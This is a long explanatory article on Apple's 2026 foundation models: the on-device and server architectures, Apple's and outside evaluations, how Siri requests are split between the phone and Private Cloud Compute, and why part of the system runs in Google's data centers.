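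Making the full model larger helped less consistently. A 12-billion-parameter model pruned to the same size did slightly better on most tests, but its planning score was 37.5, well below the 45.4 of the smaller model. Core Advanced's 20 billion parameters therefore may not make it better at everything.

The researchers also found that in the first layer, the predictor chose nearly the same units for every subject. In later layers, it chose many of the same units for prompts about mathematics and physics, but different ones for history and law. Apple probably added shared experts because there's little point in reloading parameters that almost every prompt needs.

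### What the speed test in the paper can show

Hou and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia graphics card, with 4,000-token prompts and 100-token answers. Choosing and loading the units took 0.11 seconds. The pruned model began its answer after 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.85 for the full 9-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the ordinary 3-billion-parameter one. It wrote four answers in 5.6 seconds, about the same as the ordinary small model. An ordinary mixture of experts with 2.7 billion active parameters took 28.4 seconds.

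They attribute that last result to the time it takes to read so many experts, but this can explain only part of it. The card can read about 768 GB per second, so reading 2.7 billion parameters at 16 bits should take roughly 7 milliseconds per token. Even if the card generated the four answers one after another, the reading would take less than three seconds in total. Inefficient software for mixtures of experts probably caused much of the rest, and the fivefold difference is a poor guide to what would happen on a phone.

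The paper's test supports the idea that making one selection per prompt can preserve most of a larger model's quality. The paper's version didn't change its selection in the middle of an answer. The test also didn't involve flash storage, since the loading was far too quick for that, so any evidence that Apple made the idea work from flash has to come from the finished product.

### What Core Advanced costs a Mac

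Some of that evidence comes from Simon's tests on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model and its safety software held 2.0 GiB of memory, of which the safety software accounted for 0.7 GiB. An open model of the same class, running in the usual way, held about 15 GiB.

The model ran on the Neural Engine, the part of Apple's chips designed for AI calculations, and drew about 4 watts while the graphics processor sat idle. On a set of 20 math problems, it used roughly one-third as much energy as the best open version he tried, but it ranked last of the four models in math. Twenty problems are too few for a precise ranking, and Apple tells developers to avoid using the model for math, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles summaries or dictation. It does suggest that having 20 billion parameters in flash does not make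 up for weak reasoning.

Simon also found a tiny second model whose name suggests that it drafts text for the main one. In this technique, called speculative decoding, the small model predicts a few tokens ahead and the main model checks them together in a single run. After "Looking forward to seeing", the small model might predict "you on Friday". If the main model would have produced the same words, the phone gets three tokens in little more time than it takes to generate one. If only "Friday" differs, the main model keeps "you on" and continues with its own word.

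All these measurements come from a Mac with four times the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro. A phone might keep fewer experts in memory and read from flash more often, so its energy use and speed could be quite different.

### Apple's quality tests

Apple's own graders compared answers from AFM 3 Core and the 2025 model to the same prompts, judging how well each answer followed the instructions, whether it was true and how it was presented. They preferred the new model on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%, and presumably had no preference on the remaining 31%, so the new model won about two-thirds of the comparisons that had a winner. For questions about images, it won more than 61% of them.

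Apple tested the voice and dictation features of Core Advanced. Listeners rated the new Siri voice 4.15 on a five-point scale and the existing one 3.87. The gap was larger for casual language, such as a text message read aloud, at 4.24 to 3.82. Apple regards a difference of 0.1 as highly noticeable. In dictation, evaluators preferred the new system overall on 44.7% of samples and the old one on 17.6%. They also preferred the new system on each of six narrower criteria, including punctuation and how it handled hesitations.

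These are large improvements, but they don't show how the models compare with the rest of the industry's. Apple compared them only with its own older products, whereas in 2025 it had also published comparisons with models from Google, Alibaba and others. It ran the tests itself on versions still in development, and it didn't say how many prompts it used. A grader who works for Apple may also recognize and prefer the style of answer Apple was aiming for.

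The results for Core Advanced have a bigger gap. Apple published no score for its written answers and no comparison with AFM 3 Core, so it is unknown how much better Siri's text answers are on a device with the larger model. Both of Core Advanced's features used the smallest setting, with 1 billion active parameters, so it is also unknown whether the 4-billion-parameter setting makes much difference.

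### Which devices run which model

When Apple announced the models, the only iPhones that could run Core Advanced were the iPhone 17 Pro, iPhone 17 Pro Max and iPhone Air (Metz, *Only 3 iPhones are getting the best version of Siri AI*, 2026). It also runs on newer iPads and Macs (Deccan Chronicle, *Apple’s Most Powerful On-Device AI Model Requires iPhone 17 Pro, iPhone Air*, 2026). Other devices that support Apple Intelligence use AFM 3 Core.

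| | AFM 3 Core | AFM 3 Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion, all active | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active |
| Where Apple keeps them | Working memory | Mostly flash storage |
| iPhones at announcement | Other models that support Apple Intelligence | 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air |
| iPads and Macs | Other models that support Apple Intelligence | Newer models with at least 12 GB of memory |
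| Features that depend on it | None announced as exclusive | Expressive voices and improved dictation |

Owners of the other devices can still use Siri AI, but without the expressive voices and improved dictation, which need at least 12 GB of memory, according to TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM*. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated the requirement excluded more than 1.3 billion devices from the advanced features. In July, Mangalam (2026) warned in *The regular iPhone 18 may miss out on two major Siri AI features* that the iPhone 18 and 18e might not meet the requirement either.

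Nicolas (2026) showed in *Teil von macOS 27* that users can send requests to Apple's on-device model from the command line, without an account or an internet connection, even on Macs with the M1 chip from 2020. The model on those older Macs is presumably AFM 3 Core.

It isn't clear why a model that used 2 GiB of memory on a Mac needs a phone with 12 GB. The operating system and the user's apps need memory at the same time, and iOS may have to close background apps to make room. An 8 GB phone would have much less to spare. Some requests may also use more memory than the Mac test did, particularly those that include images or activate 4 billion parameters. Apple could have required extra memory to keep the feature fast, or partly to encourage people to buy a more expensive phone.

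## How do the server models work, and how good are they?

Apple runs two language models on its servers: AFM 3 Cloud for everyday work and AFM 3 Cloud Pro for the hardest requests. A third server model makes and edits images. Apple's graders strongly preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the server model it replaced, but Apple has not published a comparison of its 2026 models with any other company's.

### How parallel tracks work

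AFM 3 Cloud builds on a 2025 design called Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts, or PT-MoE. The design reduces how often chips working on the same answer have to wait for each other.

Engineers usually split a model across chips by giving each chip a slice of every layer, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip then computes only part of a layer's result, and the chips must add their parts together before any can continue. They do this twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward step. A small model with 8 layers therefore needs 16 exchanges for every token, or 1,600 for a 100-token answer.

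PT-MoE divides the model into several narrower models, called tracks, each with its own full stack of layers. Every track processes every token. The tracks run independently for a fixed number of layers, called a block, then combine their results and start the next block from the combined result. If a block has four layers, the 8-layer model needs only two exchanges per token, after layers 4 and 8, or 200 for the whole answer.

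A model with L layers needs 2L exchanges per token under tensor parallelism and L/D with tracks, where D is the number of layers in a block. Blocks of four layers therefore remove 87.5% of the exchanges. The drawback is that a track can't use the other tracks' results within a block.

In every second layer of each track, Apple replaced the feed-forward part with a set of experts and a router. When an ordinary mixture of experts is spread over several chips, the router may pick an expert on a different chip, and the token's data has to travel there and back. In PT-MoE, each track's router picks only from that track's experts, so the data can stay on the same chip.

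### What the tracks gain and cost

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Track Transformers*, tested the tracks at Apple without the experts. They trained ordinary models and eight-track models of the same sizes on the same data, then measured the speed of the largest pair on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter models, which have 48 layers:

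| | Ordinary model | Blocks of 2 layers | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per token | 96 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Wait for the first token (4,096-token prompt) | 125 ms | 99 ms | 97 ms | 94 ms |
| Time for each later token | 6.7 ms | 6.4 ms | 6.1 ms | 6.0 ms |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 63.0 | 64.6 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| School mathematics | 52.3 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 48.8 |

Removing 90 of the 96 exchanges shortened the wait for the first token by a quarter, but the wait for each later token by only about 11%. The chips evidently spent most of their time on other work, such as reading parameters from memory. The gain could be larger on Apple's servers if the links between their chips are slower than Nvidia's, but Apple hasn't published measurements from its servers.

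The benefit also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. When the server handled many requests at once, with 4,096-token prompts and 128-token answers, one version with tracks produced 32% more text per second than the ordinary model. With 1,024-token prompts and 4,096-token answers, the same version was about 7% slower. Siri probably handles long prompts with short answers more often, since a user might ask for one fact from a long email thread.

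The effect on quality is harder to judge. In the 6-billion-parameter model, blocks of eight layers cut the MMLU score from 56.0 to 36.0. The larger models lost little, and their scores rise and fall without a clear pattern, which suggests that some of the differences are chance. Wang and colleagues trained the two larger sizes on 400 billion tokens each, while Apple's 2025 server model was trained on 13.4 trillion. Apple has used blocks of four layers as an example but hasn't said what block size its own server models use.

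### Two other savings in the 2025 model

Apple also reduced the memory that the 2025 server model needed for long texts. In three of every four layers, attention covered only the latest 4,096 tokens, while in the fourth it covered the whole text. For a 32,000-token text, this would shrink the key-value cache to about 35% of its usual size.

The other saving came from compressing the finished model. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes how Apple did this with ASTC, a format for the images that cover surfaces in video games and other 3D graphics. The software stored each block of 36 parameters in 128 bits, or about 3.56 bits per parameter. The version of the format that Apple chose can't store negative numbers, so the software first subtracted the smallest value in each block and saved it separately in 16 bits, which brought the total to 4 bits per parameter.

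Apple's graphics processors already contain circuits that decode ASTC, so unpacking the parameters takes almost no extra calculation. After compression and some training to repair the damage, the model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 80.0 to 79.2, and its score on a test of following instructions rose from 89.1 to 90.2.

### What Apple disclosed about AFM 3 Cloud

Apple calls AFM 3 Cloud its "server-side workhorse" and says several upgrades to PT-MoE made training more stable and improved the model's ability to recall and reason about information in a long prompt. Apple did not say what the upgrades were, nor did it disclose the model's size or its number of active parameters, tracks, and experts.

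The best official clue to AFM 3 Cloud's size is Apple's 2025 statement that the server model it had then was comparable to Meta's Llama 4 Scout in both total and active parameters. Scout has 109 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Bloomberg's figure of 150 billion for Apple's model is roughly in line with that, since "comparable" is a loose word. With 17 billion active parameters at 4 bits each, a chip would have to read about 8.5 GB for each token. An M2 Ultra could do that at most about 94 times a second, which is easily fast enough for Siri. AFM 3 Cloud may be larger or smaller than its predecessor.

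Apple has been a little more open with app makers, who can now use a model on Private Cloud Compute in their own apps. Apple told them that the model was much bigger than the on-device ones and could handle 32,000 tokens at a time, or around 24,000 English words. It can also reason, working through a problem in writing before it answers. In a session on building with the model, Apple (2026) advertised "frontier-class" models and explained how to choose between levels of reasoning.

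Apple described the model it offers developers as the one behind many Apple Intelligence features, which sounds like AFM 3 Cloud. But the emphasis on reasoning would suit Cloud Pro better, so the 32,000-token limit may not apply to both.

### AFM 3 Cloud Pro and the image model

Apple built AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", in which a model carries out a task in steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Suppose a user says, "Move my dentist appointment to an afternoon when I'm free, and tell Mom if I can still pick her up." The model has to find the appointment, look for free afternoons, check the dentist's app for openings, and compare the new time with Mom's flight before it writes the message. If the dentist has no openings on Tuesday, the model has to revise its plan.

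Small improvements matter more in multi-step tasks because errors accumulate over the steps. If the steps are independent, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate of a five-step task from about 59% to 77%.

Apple optimized Cloud Pro for the Nvidia chips it runs on in Google's cloud, but didn't explain how. The compression probably differs from the 2025 method, which relied on circuits in Apple's processors. Apple also hasn't said whether Cloud Pro uses parallel tracks, though tests by Wang and colleagues show that the design works on Nvidia hardware.

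Subramanya's remark that Cloud Pro's quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models" is too vague to check. In MacRumors' account, he doesn't name a specific Gemini model or cite a test, and Google's best models differ considerably between generations. It is a weaker claim than saying Cloud Pro matches the best model available.

The image model, ADM 3 Cloud, creates and edits pictures for Image Playground and makes Genmoji, Apple's custom emoji. With small add-ons, it also handles more specialized edits, such as Spatial Reframing in the Photos app.

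### Apple's own results

Apple's in-house graders compared answers from AFM 3 Cloud and the 2025 server model side by side. On text prompts, they preferred the new model 64.7% of the time and the old one 8.7%, presumably with no preference on the other 26.6%. AFM 3 Cloud beat its predecessor much more clearly than AFM 3 Core did, and Apple says the result was consistent across its groups of languages. On questions about images, the graders preferred the new model 37.8% of the time and the old one 9.6%, which left more than half of the comparisons without a winner.

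The graders also scored answers one at a time, without seeing a competing answer. Apple published these results only as relative improvements:

| Score | AFM 3 Cloud over the 2025 server model | AFM 3 Cloud Pro over AFM 3 Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction, text | about 36% | about 10% |
| Following instructions | 21% | Not published |
| Overall satisfaction, images | Not published | 14% |
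| Mathematics | Not published | 14% |

A relative improvement of 10% is less than 10 percentage points. If the 2025 model had satisfied graders on half of all prompts, AFM 3 Cloud would have satisfied them on 68% and Cloud Pro on about 75%.

Together, the two text figures put Cloud Pro's score about 50% above that of the 2025 model, which Apple offered its customers until 2026. Since Cloud Pro can't exceed a perfect score, Apple's graders must have given the 2025 model less than about 67% of the maximum, provided that Apple used the same prompts and scale for both comparisons.

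The most surprising omission is a measure of tool use. Apple says it built Cloud Pro for agentic tasks, but it hasn't published how often the model completes them.

### What a preference test can show

Side-by-side comparison is a sensible way to test an assistant because many requests have no single correct answer. Two summaries of the same email can both be accurate while one is much easier to read. Graders can usually choose between them even if they would struggle to score either one.

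However, a preference doesn't show how much better an answer was. A slightly clearer layout and the correction of a dangerous mistake each count as one win. Graders can also miss errors, particularly in fields they don't know well, so a fluent wrong answer about tax law may beat a clumsy correct one. When Apple checked a sample of its preference data for the 2025 models, graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of it, mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Such disagreement can't explain a margin as wide as 64.7% to 8.7%, but it could matter when the margin is smaller.

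Apple's 2025 results show how far preferences and knowledge tests can diverge. That year it did compare its server model with competitors:

| Model | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | The same in several languages | School mathematics in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2025 server model | 80.2 | 74.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.9 | 80.2 | 90.3 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 87.5 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 84.0 | 90.3 |

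Apple's model was last in all three tests. Apple reported that the model compared favorably with Scout when human graders judged its written answers, but it was behind Qwen-3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already a year old.

AFM 3 Cloud therefore beat a model that was well behind the competition. In the 2026 comparisons that had a winner, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to Apple's 2025 model by about 7.4 to 1. If they preferred a competing model to the 2025 model by the same odds, that competitor would be roughly level with AFM 3 Cloud, and one with better odds would be ahead. This assumes that preferences carry over from one pair of models to another. Apple hasn't published a direct comparison between AFM 3 Cloud and its competitors, although it has the graders and could easily have included Gemini.

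### An independent test of the earlier server model

The best outside evidence concerns the model that AFM 3 Cloud replaced. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tested that model between December 2025 and early March 2026. At the time, Apple let people use it only for set tasks such as summarizing an email. The researchers, at two German universities, switched off some of a Mac's security protections and wrote a chat program that could send the model any question. Apple also limited the number of requests per device, so the researchers collected access tokens from several devices in their lab.

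They used the English versions of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers subjects from history to medicine and offers four answers per question. MMLU-Pro is harder and offers up to ten, so a guess is less likely to be right.

They tested the model on MMLU in two ways. In the first, called 5-shot, they began the prompt with five sample questions and their answers, and the model scored noticeably below Apple's published results. In the second, they gave no samples and told the model to reason step by step. This raised the score to between Apple's 2024 result and the 80.2 that Apple reported in 2025.

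The second method is probably the fairer comparison. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple didn't state its prompting method for 2025, but it did name the software it used, OpenAI's Simple-Evals, which by default asks for step-by-step reasoning without examples. If Apple kept that default, the independent result is a little lower than Apple's but doesn't seriously undermine it. The remaining gap could come from different settings or a different version of the questions, or Apple may have tested a slightly different model from the one on its servers. The researchers thought their settings were the most important cause.

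The gap to the best models was much larger. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the Apple model by 16.7% to 22.8% on MMLU, depending on the prompt used for the Apple model, and the gap to the top models was wider on MMLU-Pro. If those MMLU figures are percentage points, the prompt alone changed the Apple model's score by about six points, more than the gap between Apple's model and Scout in the 2025 table. The competitors' scores came from a public leaderboard with no stated prompting method, so the exact size of Gemini's lead is uncertain.

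On MMLU-Pro, the model tended to choose several answers at once for biology and health questions. In engineering, physics and chemistry, it sometimes got stuck repeating its reasoning or gave no usable answer. A typical loop lasted 22 seconds, including network time. These failures would frustrate anyone using the model as a chatbot, but Apple hadn't released it as one, and the features that normally used it gave it much narrower tasks.

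The study does not measure AFM 3 Cloud or Cloud Pro. If Apple's preference results are even roughly right, AFM 3 Cloud would probably do better on the same tests.

### The missing technical report

In June 2026, Apple promised to publish updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". In 2025, it released the equivalent report on 17 July, about five weeks after announcing the models. The 2026 report had apparently not appeared by late October, when Simon, writing about the on-device model, had to rely on Apple's June post and the 2025 report.

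Other people can now fill part of the gap. Apple lets developers use its server model if their apps have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads, so a researcher could test it on MMLU-Pro questions without disabling a Mac's protections. Apple's usage limits would slow the testing, and the researcher would still need to work out which of the two language models was answering.

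## How is a request divided between the device and the servers?

When someone asks Siri AI for something, software called the System Orchestrator gathers what the request needs, such as a message or the contents of the screen. It then picks a model to work on the request, either on the device or on Private Cloud Compute. Apple has explained what the orchestrator connects to and where many features run. It hasn't published the rules for choosing a model, so outsiders can only guess at parts of a particular request's route.

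### How the orchestrator chooses

On 8 June 2026, Federighi told journalists that on-device models can process some Siri requests entirely, while the orchestrator contacts Private Cloud Compute for "a more sophisticated question", according to 9to5Mac. Tom's Guide's *Craig Federighi on Siri AI* reports that the orchestrator itself runs on the device. Subramanya said the aim was to match each request to the model that gives "the best response at the lowest latency", meaning the shortest delay.

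Those two goals often conflict. A small model can set a ten-minute timer as well as a large one, and faster. A better comparison of three builders' quotes is worth a few seconds' wait. The software needs a cutoff somewhere between these cases, and Apple hasn't said where it is or what share of requests falls on each side.

MacRumors adds that the choice depends on the personal context a request requires. This is MacRumors' paraphrase, and 9to5Mac's partial transcript has no similar statement. Personal context could also affect the choice in either direction. The orchestrator might keep a personal request on the phone for privacy, or send it to a server because it is hard to answer, such as a question about a year of emails.

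Personal requests sometimes go to the servers. In Hindustan Times' *Inside Apple's AI architecture*, Rockwell criticizes other companies for sending personal data to servers, then says Siri handles it with a combination of on-device models and Private Cloud Compute. Apple's privacy argument therefore depends both on how much data stays on the phone and on what its servers can do with the rest.

For many features, how a request is divided between the device and the servers seems to depend only on the feature. The table draws on Apple's *Keynote* (2026), the press release announcing the wider Apple Intelligence update (Apple, 2026), and the privacy page Apple published the day it released iOS 27.

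| Feature | Where Apple says it runs |
|---|---|
| Ranking notifications by priority | Device |
| Finding a booking code when the user calls an airline | Device |
| Siri's expressive voices | Device |
| Answering a question from the web | Web lookup, then Private Cloud Compute |
| Answering questions about what the camera sees | Private Cloud Compute |
| Making a picture in Image Playground | Private Cloud Compute |
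| Answering a question about the user's messages | Either |

App makers can divide the work themselves. In Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a talk for developers, an engineer builds an origami app that writes folding instructions using Private Cloud Compute, with reasoning set to "deep". The on-device model explains jargon such as "valley fold", which saves calls to the server. The orchestrator may divide requests in a similar way.

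### What the orchestrator can draw on

The App Toolbox identifies which apps' features could serve a request. Apps join it through app intents, because indexing their content isn't enough. In the origami talk, once the engineer has indexed the messages in the app's built-in chat, Siri can report that Richard is thinking of bringing pizza to origami night, but it can't reply to him.

Once an app's developer adopts the schema for sending messages, a user can have Siri text Richard to ask for a vegetarian pizza. Siri asks for confirmation before sending the message. If the developer only indexes the app's content, Siri can find items in the app but can't act on them.

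Apps apparently can't trigger each other's intents directly. A developer assumed this in a question to Apple's engineers and named Siri and Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, as the route between apps.

The orchestrator finds personal content through the Spotlight Semantic Index, the device's catalog of messages, emails, photos and other items. Apple rebuilt the index for iOS 27 and says it adds new items almost immediately. Apple says the index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device". That statement covers the search, but a message found by the search can still go to a server if a server model has to read it.

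On-device models also interpret the screen. In the keynote, Rockwell asked "Where is this exactly?" about a photo of the coast, and Siri identified Natural Bridges State Beach. For current events, the orchestrator uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, which runs in the cloud.

### Playing the podcast that Jamie recommended

The 2024 example "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" is a fairly easy request. Suppose Jamie named the show in a text message last week.

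| Step | What does the work | What leaves the device | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the speech into text | On-device speech model | Nothing | Apple's account |
| Work out that the answer is in a message from Jamie | Probably AFM 3 Core or Core Advanced | Probably nothing | Inferred |
| Find the message | Spotlight index | Nothing | Apple's account |
| Pick out the name of the show | On-device model or AFM 3 Cloud | Nothing, or the request and the message | Inferred |
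| Find an episode | The podcast app or its online catalog | Nothing, or the name of the show | Inferred |
| Start playing | The app's play action | The app's own request for the audio, unless the user has downloaded it | Inferred from how app intents work |
| Reply aloud | On-device voice | Nothing | Apple's account |

Whether a server sees the message depends on the fourth step. Apple recommends its small model for jobs like picking a name out of a short text, so the whole request could plausibly stay on the phone. The step is harder if Jamie recommended three podcasts, or wrote only "you'd love the one I mentioned at dinner". The orchestrator might then send several messages to AFM 3 Cloud.

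The fifth step could leave Apple with a record of the show, unlinked to the user's account, even though Jamie's message never left the phone. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, includes requests "to do things like play music" among the searches Apple may store to improve its search. It doesn't mention podcasts, but Apple might well treat them the same way.

### Planning a party across several apps

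In one keynote demonstration, Justin Titi of Apple planned a party for the Brazil–Morocco World Cup match. He asked Siri for iconic dishes from both countries, then for the dessert that someone named Maria had recently mentioned. Siri found a message from which it identified the dessert as coconut cookies. Titi then had Siri combine everything into a menu and send it to a group chat.

Titi did much of the planning himself by asking for one thing at a time. A harder test would be to ask for everything in one request: "Ask the Goal Chasers to come and watch Brazil play Morocco, and send them a menu with a dish from each country and that dessert Maria mentioned."

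A model now has to break the request into parts and put them in order. Siri can start with either the dishes or the dessert, but it needs both before it can write the menu, and it needs the menu before it can write the message. Apple assigns "agentic tool use" to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, so that model is the most likely planner, although AFM 3 Cloud might be able to plan this example.

If a server model does the planning, it can't search the index directly, because the index is on the phone. The phone could predict what data the model will need and send it all at the start. Or the model could instruct the phone to look for a dessert in Maria's messages, and the phone could run the search and return the result. The second method sends less irrelevant data, but each exchange adds a delay. Apple says only that Apple Intelligence "is designed to identify the data necessary" for the model, which could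 describe either method.

The search for dishes goes to Apple's search service, where it has weaker protection. According to Apple's search page, when Siri needs the web, it may send Apple all or part of the request, and Apple may keep it. A well-trimmed query would contain only "traditional dishes of Brazil and Morocco". If the phone sent the full request, the search service would also receive Maria's name and the plans for the party. Private Cloud Compute would receive Maria's message, but under Apple's rules it would delete the message after answering. The privacy of the whole request therefore depends partly on how well Siri trims the search query.

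Apple can hide some queries with Private Information Retrieval, which lets a phone fetch an entry from a database without the server learning which one. Apple uses this to find ready-made images and Genmoji, for example. It is probably much harder to apply to an open-ended web search.

The last step happens on the phone again. Siri drafted the message, and Titi could correct the wrong dessert or the wrong group chat before sending it.

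### Why "three tiers" is misleading

Apple describes its models as running in two places, on the device and on Private Cloud Compute, which spans Apple's and Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the Google-hosted servers as part of Private Cloud Compute and requires them to meet the same core requirements. The Next Web described a "three-tier" system in which simple requests stay on the device, moderately complex ones go to Private Cloud Compute, and the hardest go to Google Cloud. This reasonably describes the physical locations, since Apple's most capable model does run in Google's data centers, but it treats Google Cloud as separate from Private Cloud Compute.

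The three-tier description also leaves out Apple's search service, which may keep what it receives, and ChatGPT, which users can choose to turn on. It makes it seem that each request goes to a single tier, but the party request would use the phone, the search service and Private Cloud Compute.

You also can't always tell from the task which company's data center will handle it. Apple built its image model for its own chips. Yet 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* found that Apple asks permission to send data to Google Cloud when people generate shapes in its iWork office apps, and for similar features in Freeform, its whiteboard app. IDC (2026), a market research firm, also said that image generation runs on Google's servers. Those features may use a different model, or Apple may run its image model on both its own chips and Google's servers.

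### What the servers receive, and what users can control

Apart from the content of a request, Apple may record its approximate size and the size of the response, which features it used, and how long it took. Apple says it can't link these records to a user's account.

Siri has traditionally sent more than that. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, lists contact names and relationships such as "my dad", the names of installed apps, the labels on people in Photos, and the music and podcasts the user enjoys. Apple could keep transcripts for up to two years. CyberScoop reported that a researcher named Magid found Siri sent location data with every request, even when it was irrelevant. The supporting data can reveal more than the question does, but both accounts seem to concern the older Siri and don't establish what Siri AI sends.

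Users can check some of the routing afterwards. In the privacy settings, they can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, choose the period it covers, and export a file of the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute. The file includes requests from an Apple Watch and those sent to outside chatbots through Extensions. The report is the best available test of the inferences above, because someone could ask for Jamie's podcast and then check the file to see whether the phone used a server.

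Users have less control beforehand. Apple's privacy pages describe no switch that keeps all Siri requests on the device. Users can withhold their location, and the February page also described a way to stop individual apps from working with Siri. They can turn off "Help Apple Improve Search", but Apple still stores searches made through Siri if a separate setting for improving Siri is on. 9to5Mac reported the Google Cloud prompt only for image features, so Siri users may not get a similar warning.

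### Without an internet connection

A phone without a connection can't reach Private Cloud Compute or the web, so Siri has only the on-device models, the index and the apps. Judging from where Apple places each part, Siri should still be able to find Jamie's message, and to play the episode if the user has already downloaded it and the on-device model can interpret the request. The party request would fail at the search for dishes, and Siri couldn't send the invitation either. For requests that the orchestrator would normally send to a server, Siri could try a smaller model or leave the request unanswered. A smaller model would be more useful for summarizing an email than for comparing the builders' quotes, where a confidently stated mistake could cost the user money.

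### Where the world knowledge comes from

Federighi said that Apple had built its World Knowledge Service "over many years", which is hard to reconcile with earlier reporting. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence & Siri Revamp In 2026* (2025), Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Apple was preparing a web search tool called World Knowledge Answers, which would summarize what it found. Apple planned to launch it in Siri in 2026 and was reportedly working with Google on it. According to a January 2026 report, Apple had scaled the project back.

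The two accounts may describe different things. Siri and Spotlight had answered factual questions from the web for years, so Apple already had some kind of search service. World Knowledge Answers was to be a product built on that service, with its own AI summaries. In the system Apple presented in June, the service only supplies information, and a model on Private Cloud Compute writes the answer. Apple may have kept the search service but dropped much of the planned product once its new models could write the summaries.

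This explanation seems more likely than Apple cutting back a service in January and rebuilding it by June. But Federighi also had a reason to stress Apple's own work, since he was answering questions about how much of Siri came from Google. His statement that Apple doesn't use Google Search as the "foundation" of its system doesn't rule out other companies supplying some of the results, and according to Apple's search page, outside providers are allowed to process and store search data.

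## Why does part of Siri run in Google's data centres, and can Google read the requests?

AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model behind Siri's hardest requests, runs in Google's data centers, most likely because Apple's own servers were too slow for it. Google owns the machines but shouldn't be able to read the requests. A user's device encrypts each request so that only software approved by Apple can decrypt it, and Intel and NVIDIA built the processors to hide data from whoever operates them. Researchers who examined the earlier system on Apple's servers found flaws, though no sign that it kept users' data. Nobody seems to have published a test of the version that runs in Google's data centers.

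### How the plan moved to Google

In November 2025, Apple still planned to run its custom Gemini model on its own Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers, which Google could not access, according to coverage quoted in *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute*. By January 2026, the companies were discussing running the iOS 27 version on Google's servers and TPU chips, which Bloomberg, quoted by Daring Fireball, called "a potential policy shift". 9to5Mac's *The new Siri chatbot may run on Google servers, not Apple’s* suggested that the newest Gemini models needed faster servers than Apple could provide.

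In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had asked Google to look into setting up servers for Siri in Google's data centers. heise online's *Siri could move to Google Cloud* described a two-stage plan in which a simplified Gemini model would first run on Apple's servers, and the chatbot would later use the latest Gemini model on Google's TPUs. heise online also asked how Apple could keep its privacy promises on chips it didn't make.

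The request was a reversal for Apple. According to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers*, which summarizes the March report, Apple had for years banned its AI engineers from using Google's cloud because of privacy concerns, and Federighi had repeatedly vetoed its use. Apple relented after Google changed its security systems in 2023.

By early June, the reports were about NVIDIA's Blackwell chips instead of TPUs, as Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Siri’s AI Comeback Could Run Through Google and Nvidia*. Apple confirmed the use of NVIDIA chips on 8 June. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have explained why they dropped the TPUs. One plausible reason is that NVIDIA already sold chips with the kind of encryption and attestation Apple needed.

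Cloud Pro is the only AFM 3 model that Apple built for these chips, although some image features may run at Google too. Apple's own PCC servers still run alongside Google's, and InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* calls the arrangement an expansion rather than a migration.

### How servers can be idle and still unsuitable

According to The Information, Apple was using only about 10% of Private Cloud Compute's capacity on average in March, and some finished servers were still in warehouses. The report also described the system as too weak for a model like Gemini. A reader of 9to5Mac's *Some Apple AI servers are reportedly sitting unused on warehouse shelves* objected that the system couldn't be both underused and too weak, because idle servers could share the work.

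Using idle servers works well when each one can hold the whole model, since ten idle servers can then answer ten more people at once. It works much less well when the model is too big for any one server. Apple could split a large model across several servers, but they would have to exchange data for every token.

Speed is the other problem. NVIDIA's B200, the chip reportedly used at Google, can read from memory about ten times as fast as the M2 Ultra, which reads up to 800 GB per second. Suppose Cloud Pro has to read 20 GB for each token and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. At best, the reasoning would take 50 seconds on the M2 Ultra and five on the B200. Adding more idle M2 Ultras wouldn't shorten that wait unless they split the model between them.

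The 10% figure was also for the old Apple Intelligence features, which relatively few people used. If the new Siri brought four times as many requests and each took three times as much computing, Apple would need 120% of its capacity. The 10% is also an average, so usage was higher during busy hours.

Some of the trouble was organizational. Apple's teams ran their servers separately, so one team couldn't use another's idle machines, and the finance department was reportedly unwilling to spend billions to overhaul the system. PCC's software also took longer to update than other servers' software. Apple may have accepted some of that delay for security, since PCC's design rules out the remote access that administrators normally use to fix a server.

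Apple may be replacing the hardware. In August 2026, iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* included pictures said to show a server chassis that holds up to 32 boards with newer Apple chips. Apple hasn't confirmed the pictures, and they don't show whether the server could run Cloud Pro.

### The five requirements

A messaging service such as iMessage can hide messages from its operator because its servers only pass them along, but an AI server has to read a request to answer it. Apple therefore tried to build a server that can process personal data without keeping it or exposing it to staff. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 design document, sets out five requirements for this server.

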